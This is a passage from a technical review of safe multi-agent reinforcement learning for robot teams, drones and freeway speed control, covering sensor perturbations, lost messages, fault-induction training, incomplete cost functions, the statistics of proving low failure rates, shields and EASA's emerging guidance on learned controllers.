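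The choice of constraint seems to depend on how much harm one violation does. Both drone methods require safety at every moment. The freeway system also applies its rules to every decision, but through masks and corrections outside the learned policy. Sheng and colleagues limit the probability of a violation in cloud computing, where the effects are usually temporary. Success in the drone tests meant that the whole flight was safe, and a policy trained under an expected-cost budget would probably be judged the same way on hardware.

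The drone, roundabout and freeway policies were all trained in simulation, so their mistakes during training harmed nobody. These trials therefore provide no evidence about methods meant to ensure safety while agents learn on real machines.

The freeway deployment also complicates the claim that a lack of safety keeps multi-agent learning out of the real world. Its policy came from an ordinary algorithm with a safety term in the reward, and hand-written rules made it acceptable to the authorities. So a system can be deployed on the road without constrained learning if engineers can write down the rules and check them outside the learned policy. That was possible here because the rules concern numbers on signs, which can be checked exactly before they are posted. For robots carrying a shared load, the equivalent check would have to predict how the load will move when several robots push it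 at once, and none of these trials attempted that.

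## Faults, changing conditions and proof of safety before use

Before a team of robots goes into service, its operator needs to know what happens when a sensor drifts, a radio link drops or a new robot joins. Training results rarely show this, because the usual simulator gives correct observations, delivers every message and keeps the team the same. Most of the algorithms' guarantees depend on similar conditions and a cost function that covers every relevant kind of harm. The operator also needs to know how much evidence supports a claimed failure rate.

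### Wrong observations

In the corridor example, the shield stopped the two robots 0.4 metres apart, so an error of half a metre in the measured gap could cause a collision. Learned policies can also become less safe when their inputs are slightly wrong. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested this with four constrained algorithms on three simulated benchmarks: the half-cheetah, a pair of robotic hands, and vehicles crossing a junction without traffic lights. Three of the algorithms (MACPO, MAPPO-Lagrangian and HASAC-Lag) limit the expected cost, and the fourth, WCMASAC, limits the average cost of the worst outcomes (a CVaR constraint).

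The table shows the average safety cost per episode in the hand task, where six agents turn two objects and incur a cost whenever one particular finger leaves its permitted range.

| | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | WCMASAC | HASAC-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct inputs** | 66.1 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 26.9 |
| **Random noise, three agents affected** | 128.8 | 0.0 | 8.1 | 46.9 |
| **Worst disturbance tested, one agent affected** | 106.5 | 8.3 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
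| **Worst disturbance tested, three agents affected** | 129.8 | 21.4 | 26.3 | 50.1 |

For MACPO, random noise was about as harmful as the worst disturbance. MAPPO-Lagrangian had no violations under random noise, so testing it only with random noise would have missed its weakness to the worst disturbance. WCMASAC's cost more than tripled under the worst disturbance, presumably because its constraint covers the worst outcomes in training, where the inputs were correct.

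None of the worst disturbances in the table lowered the team's average reward, so an operator who monitored only task performance would not have noticed them. These disturbances are a worst case because computing them requires full knowledge of the agents' networks. Random noise is closer to an ordinary sensor fault, though a sensor stuck at one value would behave differently from both.

The study also gives an upper bound on the extra cost from one disturbed step. If $m$ agents receive inputs that are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the bound is

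$$2\,m^2\,\epsilon\,L\,B,$$

where $L$ measures how sharply a policy reacts to its input and $B$ is the most that one agent's action can change the expected cost. The square suggests that each additional faulty agent does more harm than the last. But the same assumptions give a tighter bound. If the agents' policies change one at a time, each change adds at most $2\epsilon L B$, so the total is at most $2m\epsilon L B$. The measurements also show no sign of a square, which would make three affected agents nine times as costly as one. In the hand task, they added between 1.6 and 3.2 times as much.

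### Lost messages

Several methods need communication while the team is working. DeCOM's agents exchange proposed actions at every step, MAMPS relies on a central computer, and robots under factored shields request permission to cross from one block to the next.

In the ride-hailing simulation, DeCOM agents that did not receive their neighbours' proposals violated both cost limits. These agents had also trained without the proposals, so a team that trained with them and suddenly lost them would probably do worse.

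A common-sense precaution is for robots to brake when messages stop arriving. Suppose the two robots in the corridor exchange positions every tenth of a second, and the link fails when they are 10 metres apart, each moving at 4 m/s. As in the shield's calculation, both can still stop in time after two steps but not after three, so they would avoid a collision if both braked after the second missed message. If the link fails in only one direction, only one robot misses messages, and it has to brake early enough for the other to see it slowing and respond.

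Stopping does not always help. If three robots are carrying a payload and one stops because its radio has failed, the other two may pull the load over.

Decentralised shields and contracts need no messages, but they depend more on working sensors, because each agent computes its mask from its own observations.

### A changed team

A robot that is safe among its own teammates can be dangerous among other robots. Suppose two suppliers train robots for narrow passages. The first supplier's robots learn that the eastbound robot enters and the westbound one waits. The second supplier's robots learn the reverse. Neither fleet has a collision in testing. A warehouse buys equal numbers of both. When two robots meet there, they follow the same convention half the time. In a quarter of meetings both enter and crash, and in the remaining quarter both wait.

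The successful transfers to larger teams do not test this, because every added drone or simulated agent used the same policy as the others. Contracts offer more protection because the certificate covers every combination of actions that the masks allow. A robot with a different policy can therefore join safely if it moves in the same way as the one it replaces and obeys the same mask.

A breakdown also changes the team, because one agent no longer behaves as it did in training. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2026) train the other agents to cope with this by causing malfunctions during training. Their method, MARTA, adds two learned components to an ordinary cooperative algorithm. The Switcher determines at each step whether an agent should malfunction, and which one. The Adversary then selects that agent's actions,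 either at random or to do as much damage as possible.

The Switcher receives a penalty $c$ for every malfunction, so it learns to cause one only where the expected damage to the team exceeds $c$. The penalty is meant to keep the team from becoming overcautious, as it would if an adversary were always active. At the narrow passage, for instance, if B malfunctioned in every training episode, robot A would learn never to enter, and the team would miss the reward of 3 that it could earn whenever B worked properly.

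Mguni and colleagues tested MARTA with two base algorithms on six tasks, including a grid of road junctions, cooperative foraging and StarCraft battles. With faults present, the average final return was higher with MARTA in all 12 comparisons, by 3% to 117%. The 117% figure is unreliable because it comes from three training runs in which the base algorithm averaged 2.57 with a standard deviation of 3.14. The result at the road junctions is more convincing, because one base algorithm improved from −40.1 to −24.9 and both standard deviations were small.

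At the junctions, MARTA also reduced the share of episodes with a collision. It did about as well as a competing method, EIR, when the faults in testing followed the same pattern as in training, and better than EIR when any agent could fail at any step. But MARTA has no safety constraint. It raises the reward that a faulty team can earn, so collisions fall only as far as the reward discourages them. The convergence proofs cover tables of values and linear approximations but, as Mguni and colleagues acknowledge, not deep networks.

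### What the cost function leaves out

The cost in the hand task depends on only one finger. A policy with zero cost could still drop both objects or strain another finger, and none of the compared algorithms would detect a violation.

The harm from an incomplete cost depends on what the cost misses. Suppose contact sensors in a warehouse miss one collision in five at random. A budget of 0.01 recorded collisions per crossing then allows 0.0125 real ones, and an operator can correct for this by lowering the budget by a fifth. If the sensors instead miss every slow sideways contact, the budget doesn't limit such contacts at all. Training will even reinforce them if they save time, because they earn reward and add nothing to the recorded cost.

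Stricter formulations do not solve this, because a state-wise constraint or a shield enforces the rule as the designers wrote it and does not cover what they left out. A written rule is at least easier to review than a trained network. For example, a reviewer can see that two of the freeway's rules conflict by reading them.

### Three million hours

Suppose an operator wants to show that a team fails less than once in a million hours. If failures occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To reject a rate of $\lambda$ or more with 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05:

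$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}.$$

For a failure rate of one in a million hours, that means about three million hours without a failure. A single team would need about 340 years, and a thousand identical teams would need about four months. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, and if two occur, to 6.3 million.

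Hours of operation are counted for the whole team. Ten robots working together for an hour provide one hour of evidence about the team, not ten, because some of the failures that matter arise from how the robots interact. The hours also have to represent the conditions of use. Three million hours in quiet warehouses provide little evidence about safety in a crowded one.

Strictly speaking, the count of test hours has to start again after retraining, because those hours were accumulated with the old policy. Even a tiny difference between the old and new policies adds up over many decisions. A drone that chooses an action 50 times a second makes 180,000 decisions an hour. If the retrained policy differs in one decision in a million, then about every five and a half hours the drone will do something the old policy would not have done.

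New team members make testing harder. A warehouse running three software versions on ten robots can have 66 mixtures of versions, each in principle a different team. If robots interact only in pairs, only six pairings of versions need testing, but this shortcut would not work for robots carrying a shared payload.

A separate safety layer, or shield, can reduce the testing needed to show that a system is safe. Suppose the learned policy proposes an unsafe action once every 100 hours, and the shield fails to stop one in 10,000 of these. The team then has an accident about once in a million hours. To show that the shield is this reliable, engineers need to see it stop about 30,000 unsafe proposals without a failure. They can generate these on a test rig in far less than the three million hours the policy would take to produce them in normal operation. The test remains valid after retraining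 as long as the new policy's unsafe proposals resemble those on the rig.

The accident rate, however, can change when the policy is retrained. If the retrained policy proposes an unsafe action every hour, the same shield allows an accident about every 10,000 hours. The operator therefore still has to measure how often each new policy proposes an unsafe action, although this takes hundreds of hours rather than millions.

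### What the European aviation regulator asks for

Aviation offers an example of what a regulator may expect from a learned controller. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) wants evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably within its declared operational domain, meaning the conditions it is designed for, according to its paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. This evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring and control over which version is in use.

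The paper also suggests that authorities ask developers whether the evidence covers abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how the operator will detect declining performance, changes in the data or cyber threats after deployment. EASA warns that such systems may be sensitive to model updates, but the paper does not specify how much of the earlier evidence remains valid after an update.

EASA's guidance covers reinforcement learning only in draft. Its Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, deals with machine learning that assists people or works with them under human oversight. Proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be in another place or not present at all. EASA (2026) published it in June for comments until 12 August, and still described it as proposed in its September paper. A drone team that flies without real-time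 supervision would probably count as advanced automation.

Rulemaking is further behind. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA plans to extend them to reinforcement learning later. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base this work on Issue 02.

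*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes existing standards, such as DO-178 for aircraft software, as insufficient for developing AI-based systems. These standards are meant for software that engineers derive from written requirements, whereas a learned system gets its behaviour from data. Researchers have started to adapt assurance methods to reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, a method for building a structured argument that a machine-learning component is safe. The paper's running example is a single wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without colliding, so it does not address how teammates affect one another.

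A developer of learned drone teams therefore has no finished EASA guidance on reinforcement learning to follow. The lack of guidance makes approval harder to plan but does not prohibit using such teams. It also cannot explain why so few learned teams work in warehouses, where aviation rules do not apply.

### Checked rules or testing and monitoring

A state-wise rule enforced by a separate layer seems to fit EASA's expectations best. Engineers can write the rule down as a requirement, state the conditions under which the layer's model holds, and test the layer on its own. EASA also suggests that AI-based tools used by approved aviation organisations may not need qualification if their outputs are fully and independently verified. That concerns tools rather than flight controllers, but the reasoning is close to the argument for shields.

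A cost budget is still useful for stating what the public or a regulator may want, because a target such as one accident per million hours is itself a limit on expected cost. It is hard to show that a learned policy meets such a target. A training log may show an average cost below the limit, but it covers far less than the three million hours needed, and only the conditions in the simulator.

The opposing view is that careful testing and monitoring can be enough. Mguni and colleagues object that safety layers need checks at every step, which require more computation as the team grows, and that training agents to handle faults avoids this. Their objection is somewhat persuasive for large teams, since exact shields have so far worked mostly with small ones. It would be more persuasive if the agents they trained had met an explicit safety limit.

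Testing is most convincing when failures are mild and decisions are frequent. The freeway's 67 gantries make a total of about 193,000 decisions a day. If those decisions were independent, about 16 days of testing could show that fewer than one in a million breaks a given rule. Because traffic in one half-minute resembles traffic in the next, the decisions are not independent and the test would take longer, but it would still be feasible. A bad speed limit during the test would be unlikely to hurt anyone, but the same approach would be unacceptable for a failure that kills somebody.

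Monitoring works best when it tracks warning signs that are more common than accidents. Suppose a fleet logs 3,000 hours a day and its accident rate rises tenfold, from one per million hours to one per 100,000. The first accident at the new rate would come after about a month on average. If the rate rose because the policy proposes unsafe actions ten times as often, the shield would intervene about 300 times a day instead of 30, and the operator would notice from its log within a day. Without a shield, the operator can compare the cost that the agents' networks predict with the cost that occurs. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes this defence but does not test it.
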